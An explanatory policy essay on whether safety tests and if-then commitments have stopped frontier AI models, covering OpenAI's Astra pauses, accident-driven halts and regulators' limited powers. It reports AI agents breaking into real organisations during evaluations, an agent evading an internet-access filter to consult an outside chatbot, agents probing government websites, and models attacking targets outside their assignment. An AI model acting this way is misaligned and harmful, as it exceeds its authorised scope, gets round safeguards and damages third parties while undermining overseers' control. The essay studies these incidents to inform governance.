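The August halt on Astra looked most like an if-then commitment. Reuters reported that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and that it paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

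OpenAI's framework once made "critical" sound more like a point at which development would stop. Under the 2024 version, as Karnofsky described it, the company could develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. A model with critical abilities could still pass if the safeguards worked well enough, and OpenAI has since revised the framework, so the release did not necessarily break its rules. But the episode shows that a conditional pause can be short, because it lasts only until the company is satisfied with the safeguards, which in this case took under four weeks.

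Accidents caused the next two halts. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Axios reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the breach. Anthropic described its own halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

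These accidents complicate the case for testing first, because both companies' models did the damage during cyber tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network has to let it try, and these tests did not keep the models contained. A law that required more such tests would also need rules for containing the models. Anthropic's halt stopped some evaluations as well as some training, so for several weeks the company learned less about its models' cyber skills.

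Accounts differ on why OpenAI halted training in September. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, attributed the halt to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its agents' actions rather than to a test score. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

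OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test can stop a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was closer to Hubinger's safety evaluation than to a capability evaluation, since the problem was what the model tended to do. It is unclear whether OpenAI set a pass mark in advance or decided after seeing the results. OpenAI had also just had months of bad publicity over agents that exceeded their limits, so the same results might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

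Anthropic later decided to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks as a planned precaution. No failed test or new accident forced the delay.

### Has a public authority stopped a model because of a test?

The closest American case is the White House's block on wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. Officials were responding to a capability that tests had revealed, but they had not announced a threshold and were not obliged to act on any test result.

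Britain's AI Security Institute found worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, but the model stayed on the market. The institute tested a version of the model before release with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute published the result more than three weeks after the release began. Customers get the model with its filters on, so the result does not show that the released product was unsafe. But the institute could not have blocked the release even if it had judged the product unsafe.

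Authorities elsewhere have stronger powers. The European Commission can recall AI models but has not publicly done so with a frontier model. China's security assessments hold back AI services, but mostly over political content. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023, but on privacy grounds.

Mehta sees a general gap between discovering a risk and acting on it. At the time of writing, neither the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing center had the authority to demand incident reports or enforce a response. Mehta proposes sending each serious finding to a group of experts who have agreed in advance on responses, such as cutting off access to a model or isolating it from the internet. The system would start as a voluntary pilot, so companies could refuse at first.

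In September 2024 Karnofsky thought that policymakers might be ready to write laws based on if-then commitments in about two years. By December 2026 no Western legislature had passed a law naming a test result at which a developer must stop. California's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to follow their own published plans. But enforcing those plans gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company gave other reasons, but the state no longer had such a pledge to enforce.
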